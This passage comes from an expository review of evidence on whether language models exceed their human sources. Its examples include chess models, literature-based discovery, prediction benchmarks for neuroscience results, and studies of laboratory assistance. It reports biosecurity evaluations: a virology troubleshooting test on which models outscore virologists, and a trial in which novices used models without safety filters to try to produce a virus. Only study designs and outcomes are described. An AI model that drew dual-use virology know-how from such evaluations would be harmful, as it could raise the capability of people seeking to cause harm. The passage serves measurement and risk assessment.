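Denoising works when all the sources cover the same questions and make independent errors, as in the result with 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts.

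Selection works when people write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers every legal question correctly and every cryptography question wrongly, while a cryptographer does the reverse. Each scores 50% on a test with equal numbers of legal and cryptography questions. If the lawyer writes 90% of the legal text and the cryptographer writes 90% of the cryptography text, a model that copies the text at temperature 1 is right 90% of the time. Proposition 1 doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when every source contributes equally to every question.

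Abreu and colleagues prove a condition that any two experts *a* and *b* must meet for a model that averages their text in this way to beat both. Let *r*ₓ be an expert's expected reward on question *x*, and *g*(*a* | *x*) the share of the text on that question that comes from *a*. Averaged over the test questions, the product

[*r*ₓ(*f*ₐ) − *r*ₓ(*f*_b)] × [*g*(*a* | *x*) − *g*(*b* | *x*)]

must be greater than zero. In other words, whoever knows more about a question should usually be the one who writes more about it. For the lawyer and the cryptographer the product is 1 × 0.8 on every question.

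The researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas and made each simulated expert more knowledgeable in some areas than in others. They then varied how strictly the experts kept to what they knew. In the loosest version, an expert who was wrong about every fact in an area still wrote down a fifth of them. The model became more accurate as the experts kept more closely to the areas they knew. With enough experts, it was almost perfect, even when each knew only 1% of the facts.

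Selection can also overcome a shared misconception if the people who know better write enough. For example, 200 correct posts by ten lawyers outnumber the posts of 100 other people who each make the same legal mistake once, but not if each of those people posts it three times. The experiment probably doesn't test this case. Abreu and colleagues describe creating wrong facts by random substitution for each expert, so non-experts would seldom have agreed on the same wrong answer.

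Generalization lets a model answer questions that no single source can. One expert might know who wrote a film's screenplay, and another might know which award that writer received. Neither knows which award the film's screenwriter received, but a model that has learned both facts could combine them. For this to work, the experts' knowledge has to fit into one common structure, and the model has to learn how to combine facts instead of memorising each combination.

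For this test, the researchers used Llama 3.2, a newer model with a billion parameters. They trained it on 6 million paragraphs of single facts and 80,000 examples of two-step questions where one expert knew both facts. The model then correctly answered 34% of two-step questions that needed facts from two experts. Guessing the most common answer for each type of question gets 20%.

That is a small improvement for a model that knew nearly all of the single facts. Rephrasing the single facts in several ways raised the score to 37%, while rephrasing the two-step examples made no difference. The score passed 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate step, such as the screenwriter's name, before answering. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the problem into skill selection, since each separate step has some expert who can answer it.

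The researchers had a theoretical reason to expect the model to generalize. A learner that prefers simple solutions should start combining facts once memorizing every two-step example takes more storage than keeping the single facts plus a rule for joining them. The training data had 80,000 examples and only about 54,500 single facts, so this condition holds unless the joining rule takes as much storage as about 25,500 facts. Yet the model failed on most of the new questions when it had to answer directly. Real models apparently don't settle on the simplest solution as reliably as the theory assumes.

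### Whether cancelling errors adds knowledge

A sceptic can accept these results and still object that removing mistakes adds nothing to what people know. Zhang and colleagues largely agree about denoising. They write that the effect is no evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert could not devise. Denoising works only if the right answer is already the most common one in the data.

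After about move 15, almost every chess position is new, so the model has no earlier choices to count. It has to infer what players would do from similar positions. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the internal calculations of a ChessFormer, they found that it grouped positions partly by which side was winning, although no one had labeled them that way. So the model applies what players know to positions they never faced. But plenty of people would still find the good moves that a 1500-rated model plays.

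Selection can produce a model that knows more than any one person, which is useful. But somebody knew each of the answers and wrote it down, so selection doesn't answer the objection either.

Generalization does answer it, because no source contained the combined answer. The screenwriter's award is too trivial to count as an advance in any field, but the same kind of step could matter much more elsewhere. Suppose one set of papers showed that a drug lowers a hormone, and another set, read by different people, showed that the hormone makes a disease worse. A model that combined these findings would produce a reason to try the drug, one that nobody had written down. Specialists might well accept that reason as new to human knowledge once they had checked it.

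The evidence for this kind of transcendence is also the weakest of the three. It comes from two-step questions about invented facts, and the model got most of the questions wrong unless it wrote out the middle step. Even when it works, generalization only combines facts that people have already stated. Finding the law behind Brahe's observations would require what Abreu and colleagues call "skill discovery", which their framework doesn't cover.

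### Strength that a chess model doesn't show

A low temperature removes a model's scattered errors, but it doesn't remove the bad moves that a model copying weak players makes because they are the right prediction. Like the model of the doctor's notes, such a model may contain better answers than it gives.

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) found signs of this in a model that, like ChessFormer, learned only by predicting the next character of game records. The model internally represented the board, and changing that representation changed the moves it predicted. It also estimated the players' skill, which helps prediction because strong and weak players choose different moves. Karvonen found the direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponded to greater skill, and shifting the numbers in that direction raised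 the model's win rate by a factor of up to 2.6.

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied the question in more detail with Maia-2, a model that predicts the move a human of a given rating would make. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to imitate a weak player but finds the best move when set to imitate a strong one. They then trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, in the model's internal calculations. The classifiers were about 96% accurate at every skill setting. Even when Maia-2 was set to play like a beginner, its calculations still represented an attack on its queen, but it often chose a move that didn't address the threat.

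The researchers retrained only the final layer, which turns the model's internal calculations into a choice of move and contains 8.2% of its parameters. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8% on positions held back from training. The share still reached 80.0% when they trained the layer only on calculations from the model's highest skill setting, so the layer had not simply learned to correct the beginner settings case by case. Without any retraining, amplifying the internal features linked to a concept raised the share to 42.7%.

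These gains are large partly because the researchers chose only positions where Maia-2 could already find the best move at a higher skill setting. They also trained a separate final layer for each concept, and these layers mostly did worse than the original on positions about other concepts. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that the related model Maia-3 relies on deeper layers as its skill setting rises, so better play may involve more than a different final choice.

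Better moves in selected positions don't guarantee better games, either. *Beyond Search-Imitation* reports an experiment that trained a chess model directly on puzzle solutions. The model got better at finding single moves in puzzles it had never seen, but its strength over whole games collapsed. Jiao and colleagues measured only moves, so their 82.8% doesn't show how well the retrained model would play whole games.

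Maia-2 also learned from players at every level, so the strength that Jiao and colleagues recovered could have come from the strong players in its data. That makes their result about elicitation rather than transcendence. Testing whether weak players' games alone can teach a model more chess than it shows in its moves would require repeating the experiment on a model like ChessFormer 1000, which was not trained on any strong players' games.

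## Predicting scientific results before they are published

Combining published facts into a new conclusion has worked at least once in medicine, although Abreu and colleagues' model did it badly with invented films. In Raynaud's syndrome, the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes tighten in the cold. By the mid-1980s there were about 2,000 articles on it, some of which linked it to thick blood, clumping platelets and overreactive blood vessels. About 1,000 other articles covered dietary fish oil, and some reported that it thins the blood, reduces clumping and makes vessels less reactive. The two groups of researchers seem not to have read each other's work, and nobody had proposed fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's.

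Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed the connection and published it in 1986. He called such conclusions *undiscovered public knowledge*, because every part is in print but nobody has read the parts together. The argument has the form "A affects B, and B affects C, so A may affect C", where A is fish oil, B is the state of the blood and C is Raynaud's.

Doctors at Albany Medical College then ran a controlled trial in 32 patients. They concluded that fish oil "may improve tolerance to cold exposure", as Swanson (1989) reports in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*. One small trial provides modest support. Many such chains must lead nowhere, because A may affect B too weakly to change C, and a person found this one. But the case shows that the written record can contain a useful conclusion that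 none of its authors had drawn.

### Finding thermoelectric materials in old abstracts

Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, searched for conclusions of this kind automatically. They used Word2vec, a program much simpler than a language model, on about 3.3 million abstracts from materials research. Word2vec learns to predict which words appear near a given word. In the process, it assigns each word a vector, which here was a list of 200 numbers. Words that appear in similar surroundings get vectors that point in similar directions, and the usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

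cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. By this measure, the five materials most similar to LiCoO₂, which manufacturers use in lithium-ion batteries, were all battery materials of the same type, although nobody had taught the program any chemistry.

The same measure can compare a compound with a property. A thermoelectric material turns a difference in temperature into electricity. Some compounds had vectors close to that of "thermoelectric" even though no abstract mentioned them alongside that word or any related term. CsAgGa₂Se₄, for example, was likely to appear near "chalcogenide", "band gap" and "optoelectronic", as were many known thermoelectrics. This is Swanson's argument with many weak intermediate links instead of a few strong ones.

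Tshitoyan and colleagues treated these compounds as predictions and tested the method on past research. They trained 18 versions of the program, each on abstracts from before a different cutoff year between 2001 and 2018. They then took each version's 50 highest-ranked compounds that nobody had yet studied as thermoelectrics and looked for them in later abstracts. On average, a compound from the top 50 was eight times as likely as a random unstudied material to be studied as a thermoelectric within five years. The version trained on abstracts from before 2009 had CuGaTe₂ in its top five. Researchers first reported it as a thermoelectric in 2012, and by 2019 it was one of the best known. Two more of the five took eight or nine years to appear in the literature, and nobody had studied the other two, which contain toxic or expensive elements.

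The factor of eight is less impressive than it sounds, because random materials are easy to beat. Most thermoelectrics need a band gap, which metals lack, and when the comparison was limited to random materials with a band gap, the advantage fell to a factor of three. A list of 50 compounds chosen by specialists would have been a fairer comparison. A "hit" also means only that somebody studied the compound, so the program may partly have been predicting what researchers would study next. In Berkeley Lab's announcement, Anubhav Jain, one of the study's authors, similarly described the program's use as finding "things that people should study but haven't studied so far".

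Two other comparisons used the materials' calculated and measured properties. Physicists can calculate a compound's power factor, one component of how well it works as a thermoelectric. The average was 11.5 microwatts per centimetre per kelvin squared among 7,663 candidates that no abstract had linked to thermoelectricity. The program's ten highest-ranked candidates averaged 40.8, compared with 17.0 for known thermoelectrics. The program's ranking also agreed better with laboratory measurements of 83 materials than the physicists' calculations did, with a rank correlation of 0.59 against 0.31. Researchers had already measured those 83, so the abstracts may have contained hints about them. The top-ten result doesn't have this weakness. It covers only ten compounds and relies on calculated values, but it is the study's best evidence that the abstracts held information about materials that no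 author had extracted.

### BrainBench

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could predict what a particular experiment had found. The test, BrainBench, uses 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each abstract with the same background and methods but a different result, for example by switching the roles of two brain regions or changing "decreases" to "increases". The task is to pick the real abstract from each pair, so guessing scores 50%.

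The researchers didn't ask the models for an answer in words. They calculated the perplexity of each version,

PPL(*X*) = exp{ −(1/*t*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁) },

where *t* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. This is the average training penalty with the logarithm undone. The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice. Suppose two versions of 250 tokens differ in one word, which has a probability of 0.6 in the real version and 0.3 in the altered one. If all the other probabilities are the same, the altered version's perplexity is only about 0.3% higher, but that settles the choice. In practice, changing a word also changes the probabilities of the words after it.

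The human participants were 171 neuroscientists with an average of ten years' experience, mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and academic staff. They were right 63.4% of the time. The 15 models averaged 81.4%, and every one of them beat the specialists' average. When the researchers counted only the answers from people in the top 20% of self-rated expertise on the question, the human score rose to 66.2%. The models therefore beat typical specialists who were each working alone from an abstract. That is close to the third bar, but the best specialists in each topic might well do better than people who rate themselves highly.

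The questions that were hard for models also differed from those that were hard for specialists. On average, question difficulty had a correlation of 0.15 between a model and the specialists, compared with 0.75 between two models. The models therefore probably chose their answers on a different basis from the specialists.

The models may have been trained on the abstracts. To check, Luo and colleagues compared how far an ordinary compression program could shrink a text with how well a model predicted it. A text that compresses badly but is easy for the model to predict has probably been memorised. The Gettysburg Address fit this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. However, results for scientific articles known to be in the training data largely overlapped with results for articles known not to be, so the check can detect a text that appeared many times in training but probably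 not an article that appeared once. In another check, the models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, although the early ones were more likely to have been online as drafts when the models were trained.

### A model that had read only neuroscience

Controlling a model's training data is a more convincing way to rule out memorisation. In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, Luo, Sun and Love (2024) trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 only on neuroscience publications from 2002 to 2022. It scored 63% on BrainBench, matching the specialists. A 774-million-parameter version trained on the same publications scored higher than the specialists. Training on neuroscience alone worked less well until the researchers changed how text was divided into tokens to keep more names of brain regions and neurotransmitters whole.

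Memorisation can't explain these scores, but the small model's success makes it harder to conclude that the larger ones reason scientifically. The small model had less than 2% of the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model and was trained only on neuroscience text. If it can match specialists, statistical patterns in the neuroscience literature may be enough for the task.

Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, reversed every publication letter by letter, so that "neuron" became "noruen", and trained GPT-2 models on the result. These models scored slightly higher on BrainBench than models trained on normal text, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The reversed text was harder to predict overall, and the difficulty of test items for these models correlated even more weakly with their difficulty for human specialists (0.05, against 0.13 for models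 trained on normal text). The researchers conclude that language models are general pattern learners, and that success at such tasks is poor evidence that they process language as people do.

Reversed text contains all the information in the original, so a model could in principle learn facts about the brain from either. But the experiment rules out any explanation that depends on reading the way a person reads. A plausible remaining explanation is that many papers report similar effects from similar treatments, so a model trained on them can guess what the next paper will report. If the papers are right, this regularity exists in brains as well as in text, and specialists rely on it too, though they have read far fewer papers. Of the four kinds of understanding, BrainBench demonstrates prediction but not a causal account, because it never tests whether a model would still be right under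 conditions unlike those in the literature.

### Clues in the writing

Another problem with BrainBench is that an altered abstract may read oddly. Researchers choose their words to fit the real result, so reversing it may leave phrases that no longer suit the abstract. A model could detect the awkward wording without any knowledge of neuroscience.

Luo and colleagues found that the models did much worse when they were given only the altered sentences, without the background and methods. So the altered sentences didn't give the answer away by themselves, although they could still clash with the wording elsewhere in the abstract. The scores also fell when the researchers swapped in sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield, which shows that the models needed the details of the particular study.

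The researchers also had GPT-4 alter 100 abstracts. Text written by one language model should look fairly natural to another, so odd wording should help the models less here. The models still clearly beat the specialists on these abstracts, but *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* reports that the gap was smaller. This could be because the human edits contained some clues, though GPT-4's edits may also have been easier for people to spot. Odd wording could therefore explain part of the models' lead, but probably not all of it.

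A harder objection to answer is that the conventions of scientific writing make results guessable. Authors already know how a study ended when they write the opening of its abstract. If they open by calling a brain region's role in fear "poorly understood", they have probably found that it has one. Journals also prefer experiments that worked. The specialists could use the same hints, but the models may know these conventions better after reading hundreds of thousands of abstracts. BrainBench can't separate knowledge of the brain from knowledge of how neuroscientists write, because both versions of each abstract keep the original introduction.

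### Tests without the authors' abstract

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) gives models a description of the experiment instead of the abstract. Specialists wrote its 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology from papers published after March 2025, a date chosen to fall after the models' training data ended. Some questions are multiple choice, and others ask for a number or an answer in the model's own words. The 15 models had no web access and scored between 14% and 26%. Specialists answering questions in their own subfields scored about 20%.

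The models' large lead on BrainBench had shrunk to almost nothing. That fits the objection about conventions but doesn't prove it, because predicting a number is also much harder than choosing between two abstracts. The newest models tested were from the generation of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which their developers have since replaced.

The specialists were much better at judging which outcomes they could predict. Sehwag and colleagues asked both the specialists and the models to rate how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. Specialists were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated least predictable and about 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. A laboratory could therefore use the specialists' ratings to decide which of their predictions to act on, but the models'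 ratings would not help it identify their correct predictions.

On BrainBench, by contrast, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy. The difference may be due to how the researchers measured confidence. Luo and colleagues calculated it from the gap between the two perplexities, while Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. The models in *SciPredict* may have had a usable internal signal that they failed to express, as often happened with the models that Gekhman and colleagues studied, but the stated ratings alone aren't enough to tell.

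The models also had trouble identifying which facts mattered. Background facts chosen by specialists raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, but background the models wrote themselves usually lowered it.

Forecasts of AI research give another reason to distinguish what models have learned from what their answers show. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which models predict which of two research ideas will work better. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than guessing, even with a program that fetched relevant papers for them. Yet *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that much smaller models trained on such comparisons matched or beat the leading general models. Although its test covers only research on language processing,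 it suggests that past results contain usable patterns that general models don't apply unless trained to.

### Experiments that nobody had published

A paper's results can leak into training data or turn up in a web search. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes 100 tasks from recent papers and, to avoid this problem, 16 based on unpublished laboratory work. The researchers tested twelve current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model had up to eight hours to search the web and run calculations, but was not allowed to look up the results.

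Each task describes a set of experiments and asks the model to rank them by outcome. The unpublished tasks included ranking variants of an antibody by how strongly they bind to their target, and ranking reaction conditions by how much product they yield. The score is a rank correlation. If there are *n* experiments without ties, and *d*ᵢ is the difference between the submitted and the measured place of experiment *i*, it is

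ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*ᵢ² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)].

A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and random rankings average 0. With five experiments, a ranking that swaps the first with the second and the fourth with the fifth scores 0.8.

On the published tasks, the models averaged between 0.23 and 0.48. In a typical run, the model put 64% of pairs of experiments in the right order, where guessing would get 50%. The researchers tested 13 entries, counting GPT-6 Astra twice because they ran it at two levels of effort. On the unpublished tasks, 12 of the 13 did significantly better than chance. Eleven entries completed enough of these tasks for a meaningful average, and their averages ranged from 0.21 to 0.41. So current models can predict something about experiments whose results they can't have seen. These scores compare the models only with chance and don't show whether a specialist would do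 better or worse.

The averages combine tasks with very different scores. When the models ranked ten battery electrolytes by conductivity, every entry scored between 0.89 and 0.95. When they ranked eight of these electrolytes by the voltage range each can withstand, the scores ran from −0.55 to 0.07, which means many entries did worse than a random order would on average.

Tu and colleagues trace many failures to an assumption that outcomes rise or fall steadily with conditions such as temperature. In experiments where such a condition varied, a quarter of the models' rankings followed it almost exactly, compared with 11% of the measured rankings. In one task, a strain sensor's response at four temperatures had almost no steady relation to temperature, but 10 of the 13 entries ranked the results in order of temperature. The models' rankings also agreed more with one another (0.52) than with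 the measurements (0.33). Similarly, questions on BrainBench that were hard for one model tended to be hard for the others.

This exaggerates how badly the assumption would do in an ordinary laboratory. The researchers tried to leave out experiments with a steady trend, because a model could score highly just by extending the trend. They also chose most of the published tasks partly by how GPT-6 Astra had scored on them in a pilot, so the averages don't represent science as a whole. They did not use model scores to choose the unpublished tasks.

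Raising GPT-6 Astra's effort setting from medium to the highest level didn't improve its predictions either, even though it typically worked almost five times as long. Luo and colleagues had suspected that neuroscience results depend on many noisy signals rather than a chain of deductions, in which case step-by-step reasoning would add little. This result is consistent with that, although a model may also spend the extra hours calculating the wrong thing.

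Evidence is scarcest for medicine and biology. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 56% of the published tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 refused 69%, in every case because a safety filter flagged a biological risk. Both refused all the medical tasks, so two of the highest-scoring models have no medical results.

### Whether good predictions need an explanation

Luo and colleagues expect language models to overtake people at prediction but think human specialists will still provide the explanations. "Prediction is very important, but not everything," they write. Tu and colleagues found that trying to explain had opposite effects in two of their tasks.

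In the first, the models ranked eight light-emitting compounds by how efficiently they glow. All 13 entries used hours of quantum-chemical calculations, but to score well a model also needed to identify the right cause of the differences in efficiency. The five entries that ranked the compounds by the processes that drain energy from the glowing state scored between 0.55 and 0.88, while the four that relied mainly on how strongly the compounds emit light scored between −0.50 and 0.17.

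In the second task, the models ranked 271 gels by the force needed to pull them off glass. The ten entries that did well all captured how the force rises and falls with the proportions of the main ingredients. One entry instead calculated how strongly the ingredients stick to silica, the main component of glass, and scored −0.38. That method seems closer to an explanation, but it did worse than a rule of thumb about the recipe. So in this task too, a high score doesn't prove that an entry is based on a causal explanation.

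Even very accurate prediction of this kind would be weak evidence about the fourth bar. A model that has learned from past papers does well when the next result resembles earlier ones. Luo and colleagues point out that a result the model predicted with high confidence might be only an incremental advance, while a study that contradicts its prediction could lead to a breakthrough. These models may therefore be worst at predicting the findings that most change what a field understands.

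## Virology questions and laboratory skill

Everything in BrainBench comes from text that neuroscientists chose to publish. A common objection to learning from text is that text leaves out tacit knowledge. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Most cyclists can't explain how they keep their balance, and an explanation wouldn't help a beginner much.

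Polanyi claimed that people can't put some of their practical knowledge into words, which is a stronger claim than that they seldom write it down. Other practical knowledge is missing from books only because nobody bothered to include it, and a specialist could easily state it if asked. A model may pick up that kind of knowledge from a forum post or a thesis footnote. Knowledge that specialists can't put into words would be much harder to learn from text.

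Laboratory troubleshooting seems to need both. A published method usually describes a procedure that worked and leaves out most of the ways it can fail. When an experiment goes wrong, a researcher has to decide which of many possible causes to check, sometimes based only on how the cells look. Researchers traditionally learn to do this by working beside someone who already can.

### A test that virologists wrote from experience

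Jasper Götting and colleagues introduced the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025 to measure this sort of practical knowledge. It covers methods that are useful in ordinary research but could also help someone cause harm, and it leaves out openly hazardous material. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio reports in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that it collected more than 500 questions from 68 specialists, who drew on their own laboratory work. After review, editing and a trial on non-experts, 322 questions remained, 221 of which include an image.

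In the multiple-response version, each question comes with four to ten statements, and the person or model has to select all the correct ones. If *S*ᵢ is the set of correct statements for question *i*, and *Ŝ*ᵢ is the set selected, the score over *N* questions is

(1/*N*) Σ **1**[*Ŝ*ᵢ = *S*ᵢ],

where the bracket counts as 1 if the two sets match exactly and 0 if they don't. Someone who tosses a coin for every statement has one chance in 16 of getting a four-statement question right, and one in 1,024 with ten statements.

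Specialists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own areas of virology. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test. Each specialist answered only some of the questions, so it is fairer to compare o3 with each person on the questions for that person's area. According to METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, o3 beat 94% of the specialists by that measure. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models ten times each and also found that o3 scored about twice as high as specialists on the questions without images.

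All-or-nothing marking magnifies small differences, so someone who scores twice as high doesn't necessarily know twice as much. Suppose every question had five statements. Someone who judged each statement correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, would score 22%, while someone who was right 85% of the time would score 44%.

Models have improved since then. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and it scored 52.0%, higher than every specialist who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already outscored them all too. A revised version of the test from July 2026 has 279 questions, 107 of them without images. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on those 107 for 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of them, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, and Reflection AI's own model scored 52%, compared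 with 21.1% for specialists. GPT-5.5 was tested on a different set of questions, so comparing its score with these doesn't show which model knows more virology.

On written questions, then, models have easily cleared the first bar and probably the third. The third is uncertain because the specialists who took the test may not include the best ones in each area, which is part of a wider problem with comparing models to people. The test can't show whether models clear the fourth bar, because virologists wrote the answer key, and a model that understood viruses better than they do would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them.

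The scores are also only a partial answer to the objection about tacit knowledge. They suggest that a model can learn a good deal of practical knowledge that is hard to find in textbooks. But virologists wrote the questions and answers, so the test leaves out whatever they know but can't put into words.

### Rules that experts follow without stating them

Text can record a skill that nobody describes. A game record contains a chess player's moves but not the reasons for them, and the ChessFormer models learned to play from moves alone. Could a model also put into words the rules that experts follow but don't state?

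Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried this with mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They used a collection of online chats between tutors and children in the first five years of school, each ending with a mistake by the child. For each mistake, the collection includes the reply a novice tutor sent and the reply an experienced teacher would have given. In earlier research, interviewers had asked four expert tutors about their reasoning and condensed the answers into a three-step guide.

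Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the chats to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to list the steps in the experts' thinking. They then compared this guide with the one from the interviews.

In one experiment, GPT-4o used the guides to reply to 122 mistakes it had not seen. It also rated the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful, caring and human they sounded, and the researchers averaged the three ratings. Replies written with the model's guide scored 0.25 points higher than replies written with the experts' guide, and 0.68 points higher than the experts' own replies.

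In the other experiment, 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics each replied to five mistakes after reading one of the guides or no guide. This time the score combined only usefulness and caring. On average, people without a guide scored 0.84 points below the experts, and people with the experts' guide scored 0.43 below. Those with the model's guide scored 0.09 above the experts, which is no real difference.

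GPT-4o wrote the guide and the first set of replies and then marked the results, which could have biased the ratings. To check this, Cho and colleagues had Grok, a model from another company, xAI, rate the same replies, and the results were broadly similar. Eight people with tutoring experience also rated 40 replies. The rank correlation between their ratings and GPT-4o's was 0.71 for overall ratings and 0.54 for usefulness.

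A bigger problem for the study's title is that the model's guide made replies clearly more caring than the experts' guide did, but the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant in either experiment. One step in the model's guide is to begin by acknowledging the student's effort, and about 60% of the novices who read it opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". Teachers have long given that advice in writing. When the researchers gave GPT-4o general tips from two university websites on correcting students, its replies scored about as well overall as those written with its own guide, though they were less useful. The researchers did not measure whether any child learned more mathematics.

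So a model can turn examples of expert behavior into advice that beginners can use, but the advice probably contained little that the experts couldn't have said themselves. Tutoring by chat is also an unusually easy case because everything the tutor does appears in the transcript, while most of what a virologist does with their hands and eyes leaves no such record.

### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models could help beginners do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the usual safety filters. Everyone had four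 hours of training in how to use a language model, but none in laboratory work.

The trial had five tasks, and its main measure was how many people completed all three core ones: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type not known to cause disease. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

With so few successes, a difference of one person means very little. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial's main result rules out the very large benefit that some people feared, but the trial could easily have missed a smaller one that still mattered.

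After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies in that range.

If 20% of novices can complete a task with the internet alone, the estimate implies that about 28% would complete it with a language model, with an interval from 15% to 52%. The model could therefore reduce the success rate, leave it unchanged, or double it, but a threefold or greater increase is unlikely. The analysis put the probability of at least some benefit at about 86%. These results apply only to beginners using models from mid-2025, so the upper limit can't be used to predict what a newer model or a trained biologist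 could achieve.

There were also signs that the models helped with parts of the work. Of the people with models, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance among all participants, but was significant among those who attended nearly every session. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

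Of the groups asked to predict this result in advance, virologists were the least accurate. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports forecasts from 77 people. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. The 17 virologists gave median forecasts of 30% and 40%, while people chosen for their record of accurate forecasting came closest. The groups of forecasters were small, so the ranking may not mean much, but it is what one would expect if specialists have forgotten how much of their own skill a beginner lacks.

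### Why good answers didn't become good results

The obvious explanation for the trial's result is that models could provide instructions but not the manual skill to carry them out. Some evidence supports this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn techniques such as keeping a sample sterile better from a demonstration than from text.

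The results for the separate tasks fit this explanation less well. Growing cells was supposed to be the task that depended on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the people with only the internet managed it, and it was where the models seemed to help most. Assembling DNA depends more on information that can be written down, such as which materials to order, but the models often gave wrong answers about it. People with models first requested materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

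In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of SecureBio and the research institute RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and came to a similar view. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

One reason the models gave so much bad advice, despite outscoring virologists on this test, is that a score of 43.8% still means getting more than half of the questions wrong. Virologists get even more of them wrong, but in their own laboratories they can look something up, notice that a result is odd and try again. A beginner often can't recognise bad advice, and may lose a week finding out that it was wrong.

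The specialist who writes a test question also does part of the model's work by noticing that something is wrong, picking out the details that matter and describing them in the right terms. In the trial, the beginner had to do all that. About two-thirds of the questions in the original virology test include an image, yet 40% of the people with models never uploaded one. The models in *SciPredict* also had trouble picking out the facts that mattered.

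Poor prompting can't explain everything, because beginners can get very good answers out of models when an answer is all they need. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with access to models did better than those with only the internet, and on some tasks better than specialists. But those novices, too, started from a problem somebody else had set out for them. In the laboratory trial, people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

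Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, tested how well AI agents choose the next step in research, without any physical laboratory work. They took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, gave the agents everything the researchers had known at the time, and asked what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but seldom chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint was enough to show that they had the knowledge they needed, so much of the problem was elicitation. The test was small, with one attempt per task, and was run by a company, Gamow Labs. The criteria were based on what the laboratories actually decided, which may not have been the only sensible choice.

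OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* gives another reason why a benchmark score may not carry over to the laboratory. Everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations, which benchmarks built from the figures in published papers may leave out. Trained researchers seem to run into the same limit. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

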